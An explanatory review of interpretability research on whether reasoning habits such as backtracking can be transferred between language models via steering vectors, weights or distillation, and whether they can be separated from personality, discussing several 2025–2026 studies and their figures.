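# Can reasoning be transferred between language models, and can it be separated from personality?

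## What do "reasoning style", "personality" and "transfer" mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) and adding it. A model's reasoning style is how it works through a problem. On the same problem, one model might write two lines of algebra and stop, while another tries an approach, drops it, tries something else and checks the result. A model's personality is how it comes across to the reader, for example as warm, terse, playful or prone to hedging.

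Researchers can now link some of these differences to fairly simple patterns of numbers inside the networks, which raises two questions. Can a way of reasoning be moved from one model to another? And can it be separated from personality, so that a developer can change either one without changing the other? Answering these questions clearly requires defining "move" and "separate", which can each mean several things.

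### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Activations change with every token. The model's weights (also called parameters) are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model writes.

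*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information through a residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

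Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher can add a vector halfway up and expect the later layers to use it. The stream also has no "privileged basis", which means that if you rotate the whole space and rotate the weights that interact with it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean something by itself. Researchers look instead for a direction, a vector along which some property varies, and a direction usually involves many of the numbers at once.

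The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the space had a direction for gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as its example. If an activation reaches far along the furriness direction (has a large projection onto it), the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur.

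The claim that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is less certain than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several models represent in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and evidence for one feature does not carry over to others, so finding a direction for backtracking is no evidence that warmth has one too.

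The choice of feature also matters a lot. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recover a property from the activations. On the same boards, probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99 percent. Researchers looking for a "verification" or "friendliness" direction likewise risk defining the feature differently from how the network represents it.

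### Making a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, in order to change its behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built theirs from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting one activation from the other. The more common recipe averages over many examples. Take a set $D_+$ of passages that show the behaviour and a set $D_-$ that do not, record the activation $a(p)$ for each passage, and subtract the means:

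$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Then, as the model writes, replace each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes against the behaviour.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Three passages in which the model backtracks give activations (3, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 5), with mean (4, 3). Three in which it doesn't backtrack give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector for backtracking is the difference between the means, (3, 1). If the model is partway through a new problem with activation (1, 1), adding half the vector gives (2.5, 1.5), and subtracting half gives (−0.5, 0.5). The projection onto the backtracking direction rises from about 1.26 to 2.85 in the first case and falls to −0.32 in the second. The later layers then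 work from the changed activation.

If the model then backtracks more under a positive $\alpha$ and less under a negative one, the direction has some causal effect on backtracking. A probe alone can't establish that, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

However, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which applied this recipe to character traits, reported that steering against an unwanted trait after training also made the model less capable in general. Another problem is that the subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If passages with backtracking also tend to sound hesitant, then the "backtracking" vector is partly a hesitancy vector. This problem comes up constantly when testing whether reasoning and personality are separate.

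Sparse autoencoders can find directions without researchers choosing a behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In the description given by *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), an encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, a list much longer than $h$ in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $h \approx W_d z + b_d$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction that researchers can steer with like any other. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), one such feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model's text more about the bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists faults in these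 dictionaries: features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the same training starts from a different random seed.

### Base models, thinking models and distillation

A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score might depend only on whether the final answer is correct.

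A thinking model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes R1's training as a mix of large-scale reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek then produced smaller versions, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher). The students were models from the Qwen and Llama families. These distilled models are useful for this research because they are small enough for researchers to examine their internal workings, and they can be compared with closely related models that were not trained to reason at length.

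### Ability, style and personality

Ability, reasoning style and personality are easy to confuse. Ability is whether the model gets the right answer. Reasoning style is which reasoning behaviours the model uses, such as backtracking, verifying and setting subgoals, and when and how often it uses them. Personality is a set of stable tendencies in tone, attitude and social conduct that show across unrelated tasks. A model can check its work repeatedly and still be wrong, and models with different personalities, such as a cheerful one and a curt one, can write the same proof.

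Researchers can measure reasoning style by counting how often a model uses each kind of step. Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o label every part of a reasoning trace as one of six behaviours: initialising, deducing, adding knowledge, testing an example, estimating uncertainty or backtracking. They then compared the share of sentences under each label across models. These counts are only as accurate as the labels, and Venhoff and colleagues reported that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or found one that was not there.

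Some sentences would be hard for a human to label too. Here is an invented trace, on the price of twelve pens at three for £2:

> Twelve pens is four packs of three, so that's £8. Let me double-check, because I'd hate to give you the wrong total. Four packs at £2 each is £8, so yes.

The phrase "let me double-check" may reflect a cautious personality more than a step in reasoning. It looks like verification because a calculation follows it, but the model apologizes in advance and the calculation only repeats what it had already done.

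One test is to delete the sentence in many such problems and see whether accuracy drops, which would show whether the check helps the model reach correct answers. Another is to look at tasks with nothing to verify. If a steering vector that increases double-checking in arithmetic also makes the model write more lines like "I hope this is what you had in mind" under a birthday poem, then the vector changes something broader than a reasoning step. Even then, the distinction between reasoning style and personality may not be sharp, because a habit of checking might just be what caution amounts to in arithmetic. In that case, it wouldn't help much to ask which one it "really" is.

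The literature also uses "persona" in different senses. Here, it means a particular character that a model takes on, by default or on instruction. But *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" for eight reasoning roles, including Verifier, Planner and Explorer, and extracts a vector for each with prompts such as "Respond like a strategic planner." These roles are phases of problem-solving, closer to reasoning behaviours than to warmth or humour. A result about "persona vectors" may therefore concern either reasoning or personality, and the only way to tell is to check what the researchers contrasted to make the vectors.

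### Three routes of transfer

Reasoning could pass from one model to another through activations, weights or training data.

To make a transfer using activations, a researcher finds a direction in one model's activations and adds it to another's. This is difficult because the activation space has no privileged basis. A model works just as well with its whole space rotated, so the coordinates of two models need not match, and (3, 1) might represent backtracking in one and nothing in the other. Their residual streams may also have different lengths. This method is most plausible when one model descends from the other, or when the researcher can learn a map between the two spaces.

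With weights, the researcher subtracts one model's parameters from another's and adds the difference to a third. If $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, the recipe is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{thinking}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the amount. The three models need matching shapes for the sum to make sense at all. The difference also contains everything that changed in training, tone included.

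Distillation works through training data: a student model trains on text that a teacher model wrote. The two networks can be entirely different because only text passes between them. But that text contains the teacher's phrasing, manners and reassurances as well as its logic, and the student trains on all of it unless someone filters or rewrites the text.

The measure of successful transfer depends on what was meant to be transferred. For ability, a common measure is the gap recovered, which is the share of the accuracy difference between a weaker and a stronger model that the intervention closes. If the weaker model scores 40 percent and the stronger one 60, and the intervention raises the weaker one to 55, the gap recovered is 15/20, or 75 percent. This figure doesn't measure style, and either style or accuracy might transfer without the other. For example, the weaker model might pick up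 the stronger one's "wait, let me reconsider" without becoming more accurate.

### What "separate" can mean

Researchers use "separate" in a geometric, a causal and a behavioural sense, and showing that reasoning is separate from personality in one sense does not guarantee that it is separate in the others.

Geometric separation means that two properties have different directions. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. If the playfulness vector in the two-number model from earlier is (1, 2), its cosine with the backtracking vector (3, 1) is 5/(√10 × √5), or about 0.71, so the two overlap a good deal.

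A cosine near zero is weak evidence of separation, because even random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. A large cosine is more informative. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues describe how this weakened an earlier finding that unrelated concepts are orthogonal, since random concepts are nearly orthogonal too.

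Causal separation means that changing one property leaves the other alone. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a definition on which adding an attribute's direction must raise the probability of that attribute. Causal separation needs a further condition, that the probability of the other attribute does not move:

$$P(\text{backtracking} \mid h + \alpha v) > P(\text{backtracking} \mid h), \qquad P(\text{playful} \mid h + \alpha v) = P(\text{playful} \mid h)$$

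Subtracting the overlap between two directions doesn't always separate the behaviours they produce. In the example, the part of (3, 1) that lies along (1, 2) is (1, 2) itself, and removing it leaves (2, −1), which is exactly orthogonal to playfulness. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports this same operation on real models, at every layer. The resulting vector still produced the intended behaviour, but it also still produced the other one, at rates that reached 60, 70 and 80 percent in three test cases. So the overlap can't fully explain why the two behaviours occur together. Later layers are not linear, and a push in one direction can have effects in others.

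The opposite mismatch also occurs. *PERSONA* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", but steering with the nervous vector mainly changed nervousness, with a smaller effect on carelessness. Together, these results make it hard to tell from cosine similarities whether traits are causally separate.

Behavioural separation means that scores on one property do not change with scores on the other. It can be tested without examining the model's internals. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmark accuracy with and without various personas. This method is limited because benchmark scores mostly measure ability. A model could check its work twice as much under an anxious persona and still reach the same answers, leaving its accuracy unchanged.

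### Double dissociation as the standard of proof

The strongest test for separateness comes from neuropsychology. Patients with damage to Broca's area, a region of the brain, have trouble producing speech but can still understand it. Patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding speech but can still produce it. Each ability can fail without the other. This pattern is a double dissociation, and a version of it for language models would look like these invented figures:

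| Condition | Backtracks per answer | Warmth (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4 | 5 |
| Reasoning vector added | 8 | 5 |
| Warmth vector added | 4 | 8 |

The full table rules out a single process $p$ that drives both measures, assuming that neither measure ever falls when $p$ rises. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* sets out Schmidt and Biafora's proof of this. Backtracking is higher in the model steered with the reasoning vector than in the other steered model (8 against 4), so $p$ would have to be higher there. But warmth is lower there (5 against 8), so $p$ would also have to be lower, which is a contradiction. Testing only the reasoning vector would not have ruled out such a process, because warmth might just need a larger rise in $p$ before it changes.

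The interventions also need to be of comparable strength, or one may just do more damage overall. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) claims a double dissociation inside language models with this control. It compares two disturbances of equal size, one that turns the activation vector and one that changes its length. Turning the vector did up to 42 times more harm to general next-token prediction. Changing its length did more harm to subject–verb agreement, where accuracy fell by 20.4 percent, against 1.6 percent for turning. When the disturbances were twice as large, accuracy fell by 33.5 percent for changing the length and 12.4 percent for turning. The two functions were only partly separated, and partial separation is probably a realistic hope for reasoning and personality too.

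An old objection to double dissociation is that it assumes what it sets out to prove, that the mind is made of modules. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* discusses this objection and describes the method as supporting relative functional independence. This weaker claim suits language models, where every layer adds to the same residual stream and we shouldn't count on finding a specialized region like Broca's area. Two properties of a model could pass the test and still share most of their underlying mechanisms.

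A more awkward problem is that the proof works only if we know which way the supposed common cause would push each measure. Suppose the hidden quantity is severity, which raises backtracking and lowers warmth. Then a single cause can explain the table. The warmth-steered model is the least severe, the unsteered model is in the middle and the reasoning-steered model is the most severe. As severity rises, backtracking goes 4, 4, 8 and warmth goes 8, 5, 5, so backtracking never falls and warmth never rises. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses Dunn and Kirsner's remedy, which is to look for a "reversed association", which is a double dissociation in some conditions together with other conditions in which both measures move the same way. Here that would take one more intervention that raises both backtracking and warmth, which severity alone could not do.

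## Are reasoning habits such as backtracking controlled by directions inside a model?

A researcher can only move a reasoning habit from one model to another if something inside the first model corresponds to that habit. Backtracking does have a counterpart inside models, since several groups have found vectors that make thinking models backtrack more when added and less when subtracted. It is much less clear what those vectors represent, and whether they change the reasoning itself or just how often the model writes "wait".

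### Building vectors for reasoning habits

Venhoff and colleagues gave 100 tasks to five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and five ordinary models from the same families. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. According to GPT-4o's labels, both groups spent similar shares of their answers on restating the problem and on deduction. The distilled models spent a larger share on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and, by a smaller margin, testing examples, while the ordinary models spent a larger share on recalling facts.

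In one of the labelled traces, the model answers a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). It first looks for a real city without houses. Then it writes "Wait" and considers something that only displays cities. GPT-4o labelled that sentence as backtracking.

Venhoff and colleagues built vectors for backtracking, uncertainty, example testing and adding knowledge. They left out restating the problem, which happens once at the start, and deduction, which every language model does. Three of the distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, answered 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. For each labelled passage, the researchers averaged the activations over its first few tokens and the token just before it, because the model predicts the first word of the new step at that earlier token. They then subtracted the average activation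 over the whole dataset to get a vector for the behaviour.

This produces a candidate vector at every layer. To choose between them, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates an intervention's effect without running the model again for each one:

$$\Delta L \approx u^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $u$ is the candidate vector, $a$ is the activation and $L$ measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The derivative gives the effect on $L$ of a small change to each number in the activation. Multiplying each derivative by the matching number in $u$ and adding the results estimates the effect of the whole vector.

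The estimates peaked in the middle layers. Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and layers 15 to 18 in the smallest model. In the largest, they chose layer 24 for adding knowledge and layer 29 for the other three behaviours. The first few layers of the Llama model also had large estimated effects, but the researchers skipped them because the vectors there closely resembled the model's starting vectors for particular tokens.

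Venhoff and colleagues then steered the models on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty and example-testing vectors also worked in both directions. Most of the vectors had low cosine similarity with each other, but those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately. The researchers point out that models often express doubt just before they change course. We would also expect this overlap if the backtracking vector had picked up some hesitant tone.

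Other models show the same pattern. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that classifiers could use the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B to tell labelled reasoning steps apart, most easily in the middle layers. This evidence comes only from probes, though, not from steering.

### A backtracking direction from a model that doesn't backtrack

Training could have created the backtracking direction, or the model could have learned to use one that already existed. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model generated reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran the same traces through both models and recorded the activations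 at layer 10, so the base model was processing text it had not written.

Ward and colleagues got their best vectors by measuring roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

Adding a vector from the base model's activations to the thinking model made it backtrack more. This vector worked about as well as one from the thinking model's activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector caused any backtracking when added to the base model.

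The base model therefore seems to represent something that tends to come before backtracking, but it doesn't backtrack in response. Reasoning training appears to have connected this existing representation to the new behaviour. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept, but they don't say which. It might be something like "this argument has a problem", which would help a model predict text even if it had never learned to reason at length. The idea that reasoning training uses existing representations also motivates hybrid models, in which researchers steer a base model into reasoning.

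The vector seems to do more than make the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores directly to a vector from an earlier layer. The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably raise the scores for "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers did raise those scores, but they were worse at causing backtracking. If the effect came from raising those scores, the later vectors should have been better at it.

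The researchers also compared the backtracking vector with random noise, the average activation, a stronger copy of the current activation, and vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of them. But random noise also made "wait" more common while the text stayed coherent, so some backtracking may be a general response to disturbed activations.

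This direction alone does not determine when the model backtracks. When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, it was active across much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. They concluded that it is probably one of several signals that the model combines.

### Two nearly unrelated directions that both change backtracking

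Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found two such signals. They studied three thinking models with 32 billion parameters each (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1), focusing on what happens just after a model proposes an answer, when it can either stop or reconsider. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but about 87 percent of the traces contained only one distinct answer.

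The researchers built one vector for commitment and another for confidence. The commitment vector is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones. To build the confidence vector, they added an unfinished sentence after each proposal for the model to complete with its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activation for low scores from the average for high scores.

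They steered the models with each vector in both directions. This table shows the difference between the two extremes, at the best layer for each measure:

| Model | Vector | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
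| Distilled R1 | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| Distilled R1 | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |

The two vectors changed backtracking by similar amounts, but only the confidence vector had much effect on stated confidence. Their average cosine was 0.028, not far above what we'd expect from random directions. So two vectors can be nearly orthogonal and still affect the same behaviour. Researchers have also produced backtracking with a direction related to reward. Transferring "the backtracking direction" to another model may therefore transfer only one of several causes of backtracking.

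The commitment vector changed backtracking with little effect on confidence, but the confidence vector changed both, so the results show only half of a double dissociation.

Confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on, so the confidence vector might only have reflected position in the trace. Cheng and colleagues therefore rebuilt it from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar points in the traces. This removed 83 percent of the difference in position, and the new vector kept 89 percent of the original's effect on backtracking. For the confidence vector in Olmo 3, the logit lens gave words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. For the commitment vector, it gave "However" and "But" at the end that favours backtracking, so this vector seems to affect wording more directly.

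Confidence also seems as much a personality trait as a part of reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues had the models rewrite their proposals while steering confidence up or down, the wording often became more or less assured accordingly. The same vector changed both tone and backtracking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change them separately.

### Difficulty and the amount of deliberation

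A model might also reason for longer because it represents the problem as harder. *Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tried to separate difficulty from deliberation using activations from before the model starts reasoning. Problems of increasing difficulty followed a U-shaped curve, so no single direction captures difficulty.

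The researchers derived a direction for deliberation by contrasting prompts, then removed the parts of it that aligned with following instructions and with style. The cleaned direction showed no sign of overlapping with the difficulty curve. Steering against it cut reasoning by up to 22 percent on MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), while accuracy stayed within about one percent in most settings.

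This vector is constructed more carefully than a plain difference of means, and it suggests that a developer could shorten a model's reasoning without changing the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty. But the earlier experiments on coupled behaviours showed that removing the overlap between directions doesn't guarantee that the behaviours can be changed independently. The stronger test would be to change the model's representation of difficulty and see whether the length of its reasoning stays the same.

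### Do the vectors control reflection or only its wording?

The main objection to all this work is that the vectors may control the language of reflection without affecting reflection itself. Counts of "wait" would go up even if a steered model only wrote more empty checks, like the one on the price of twelve pens.

The data partly support this worry. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". In unsteered traces, GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences flagged this way as backtracking. Under the strongest steering they compared, the figure fell to 48 percent, so a growing share of the extra "waits" may not have marked real backtracking. But when the researchers read flagged sentences themselves, they counted about 83 percent as real backtracking.

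Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. They took proposals that a model had followed with a backtracking word and replaced them with confidently worded ones. This changed the average probability of a backtracking word by about one percentage point in two models and six in the third. Adding the confidence vector at the end of the original sentence reduced it by 48 to 71 points, so confident phrasing alone doesn't explain the vector's effect. Phrasing still mattered, because adding an extra confident sentence made all three models stop reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did.

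These tests still measure what the model writes next. To find out whether steering changes the reasoning, researchers have to look at the answers. *ReflCtrl* (2025) steered larger models away from reflection and cut their reasoning tokens by up to 43.2 percent with negligible loss of accuracy. *Reflection Steering* (2026) cut tokens by 21.8 percent on MATH-500, while accuracy fell by 0.1 points. This popular kind of result doesn't show whether the reasoning changed, because a vector that removed empty phrases would produce the same result as one that removed real checks that happened to be unnecessary.

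Harder problems are a better test because some of the checks are needed. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained one network to describe a model's activations in words and another to rebuild activations from those descriptions. Vitenko then edited the descriptions at 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, so that they predicted it would carry on instead. Vitenko used the average change in the rebuilt activations as a steering vector and added it at paragraph breaks.

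In Qwen3-1.7B, the vector shortened the model's output by 45.8 percent on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. On MATH-500, the accuracy loss grew with difficulty, from nothing at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, and versions of the vector fitted to larger Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Random vectors of the same strength did not lower accuracy on MATH-500, so a general disturbance to the model does not explain the loss.

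We would expect this pattern if the vector removed useful checks, but it isn't proof, because steering can do other damage. On the competition problems, the small model switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its attempts. Vitenko says the experiments cannot separate the loss of useful checks from other effects.

Vitenko also blocked the words that open doubtful paragraphs, at the same points and without any steering vector. This lowered the score on the competition problems by 6.5 points, almost as much as steering did. The words themselves therefore matter to the reasoning. Each new word a model generates depends on the text before it, so a "wait" can start a real check. The vectors can still do more than remove such words. In a separate test on 150 questions, two vectors each removed about 90 percent of the doubtful paragraphs, but one shortened the median reasoning by 55 percent and the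 other by only 27 percent.

*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) compared activations under instructions that encourage reflection, such as "Wait", with those under instructions that don't, such as "Answer". Steering towards reflection raised accuracy and steering away lowered it, which suggests that steering changed more than the wording. However, the gains were smaller than the losses, and telling the model to reflect worked better than steering. The gains may also depend on starting with a model that doesn't reflect much. When Vitenko reversed the VERS vector in a model that already checked its work constantly, the number of doubtful paragraphs rose from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer, but accuracy did not improve.

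An average can hide what is happening, because a model that reconsiders more may fix some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore followed individual proposals. They picked wrong proposals on problems where the model had reached the right answer at some point, and right proposals on problems where it had sometimes ended up wrong. They then let the model continue four times from each, with and without confidence steering. Adding up their counts for the three models gives:

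| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended in a right answer | Right proposals that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Towards doubt | 136 of 744 (18%) | 73 of 652 (11%) |
| None | 121 of 744 (16%) | 58 of 652 (9%) |
| Towards confidence | 97 of 744 (13%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

Steering towards doubt made the models change their answers more often in both directions, and steering towards confidence made them change less. If the vectors affected only wording, neither column should have changed. The differences are small, and the 744 continuations come from only 186 proposals, so some of this could be chance. But this is the most direct evidence so far that these vectors affect whether a model reconsiders, and it also suggests why extra doubt does so little for overall accuracy.

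## Does a base model already contain the reasoning that a thinking model shows?

Ward and colleagues' backtracking vectors did not make the base model backtrack. If some other intervention could make a base model take reasoning steps such as backtracking, transferring reasoning into it would mostly mean activating skills it already has, and a few vectors might be enough. Otherwise, the transfer would have to add those skills, which would probably require retraining.

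Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild thinking models from their base models. Without changing the base models' weights, they added vectors at selected points in the text and measured how much this closed the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least in mathematics, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

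### Building the hybrid model

The researchers first needed a list of reasoning steps. They had chosen the behaviours themselves in their earlier work on steering vectors, but this time they used a sparse autoencoder to find the steps. They had a thinking model answer exam questions on many subjects, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained the autoencoder on those averages. The versions they selected had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature had to capture a broad type of sentence. Another language model then read examples of each type and gave it a title and a description.

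The paper's 2025 preprint lists 15 categories for a distilled Llama model, including "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps". It lists only five for a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. One of those is "Metacognitive Markers", whose example begins "Hmm, I'm a bit rusty on this", which sounds at least as much like personality as reasoning.

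These small autoencoders were also less sensitive to the random seed than large ones. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one from five seeds, an average of 93.3 percent of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30 percent in earlier work on large autoencoders. They ran this check on one model.

The next step was to find a vector for each category in the base model. The researchers fed the thinking model's answers through the base model and marked every position where the two models predicted different next tokens. After a line of algebra, for instance, the base model might predict "The" where the thinking model had written "Wait". At each of these positions, the autoencoder assigned a category to the thinking model's activation. The researchers then trained one vector per category to make the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's token. In simplified form,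 they minimised

$$-\sum_{t \in D} \log P_{\text{base}}\left(y_t \mid h_t + \alpha_t\, v_{c(t)}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of positions where the models disagree, $y_t$ is the thinking model's token, $h_t$ is the base model's activation, and $v_{c(t)}$ is the vector for the category at that position. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength $\alpha_t$. The vectors act about 37 percent of the way through the layers.

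To answer a new question, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activation and picks the most active category. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model produces the token. In Venhoff and colleagues' terms, the base model supplies the "mechanisms" (the category vectors, or how to reason) and the thinking model supplies the "heuristic" (the rule for when to use each one).

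### Results for nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of competition-style problems. Four of the models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained purely by reinforcement learning. Four others are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained first on reasoning demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

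| Training | Thinking models | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | ORZ with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | about 76% |
| Distillation, smaller models | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | about 0% |
| Distillation, larger models | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | about 15–20% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | QwQ-32B | about 20% |

On GSM8K, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent, the hybrid scored 95.5 and ORZ-32B scored 97.2. The hybrid gained 26.0 points out of a possible 27.7:

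$$\frac{95.5 - 69.5}{97.2 - 69.5} \approx 0.94$$

The paper's figure of 93.6 percent comes from unrounded scores. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is built on the same base model, but its hybrid recovered only 31.8 percent of the gap on the same benchmark.

For the ORZ pairs, the hybrids steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The base model wrote everything else without help.

Venhoff and colleagues summarise the contrast as 76 percent against 11 percent. The 11 percent figure includes QwQ, and without it the four distilled models average about 8.5 percent. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the ORZ hybrids did much better than distilled hybrids of the same size at both 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

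### How the claim changed after the preprint

When Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first posted the paper as a preprint, they claimed more broadly that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pre-training, and that later training teaches them when to use those mechanisms. They did not make an exception for distillation, and even suggested that it might mostly teach smaller models when to use each strategy. Their main result was a hybrid that recovered up to 91 percent of the gap.

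The 91 percent figure came from QwQ-32B on MATH-500. In the 2026 version, the same model recovers about 20 percent on average. Recovery for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K also fell, from 81.8 percent to 31.8 percent. Both versions use the same thinking models and base model, so the amount recovered must depend heavily on how researchers build and test the hybrid.

The 2026 version changed how the steering strength is chosen, which probably matters a lot. At each steered position, the preprint's hybrid tried several steering strengths and several lengths of text to steer, then kept the resulting token to which the thinking model gave the highest probability. The thinking model therefore influenced the choice of words as well as the category. In the 2026 version, the small network sets the strength instead, so the results for the ORZ models are better evidence of what the base models can do.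 However, a low score is harder to treat as proof that a skill is missing, since a different procedure had produced a high score for the same pair.

An earlier conference abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* also grouped the models differently, with five trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled. The final version puts QwQ in its own category, which is reasonable, since QwQ learned from demonstrations first. But there are so few models that counting QwQ with the ORZ models would lower their average from 76 percent to about 65.

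### How much do the category vectors contribute?

A hybrid could improve just because any push makes the base model write more carefully. The preprint tested this with QwQ-32B on MATH-500. Besides the category vectors, that hybrid had a general vector, which captured what the thinking model's sentences had in common across categories. The researchers removed or scrambled different parts:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
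|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
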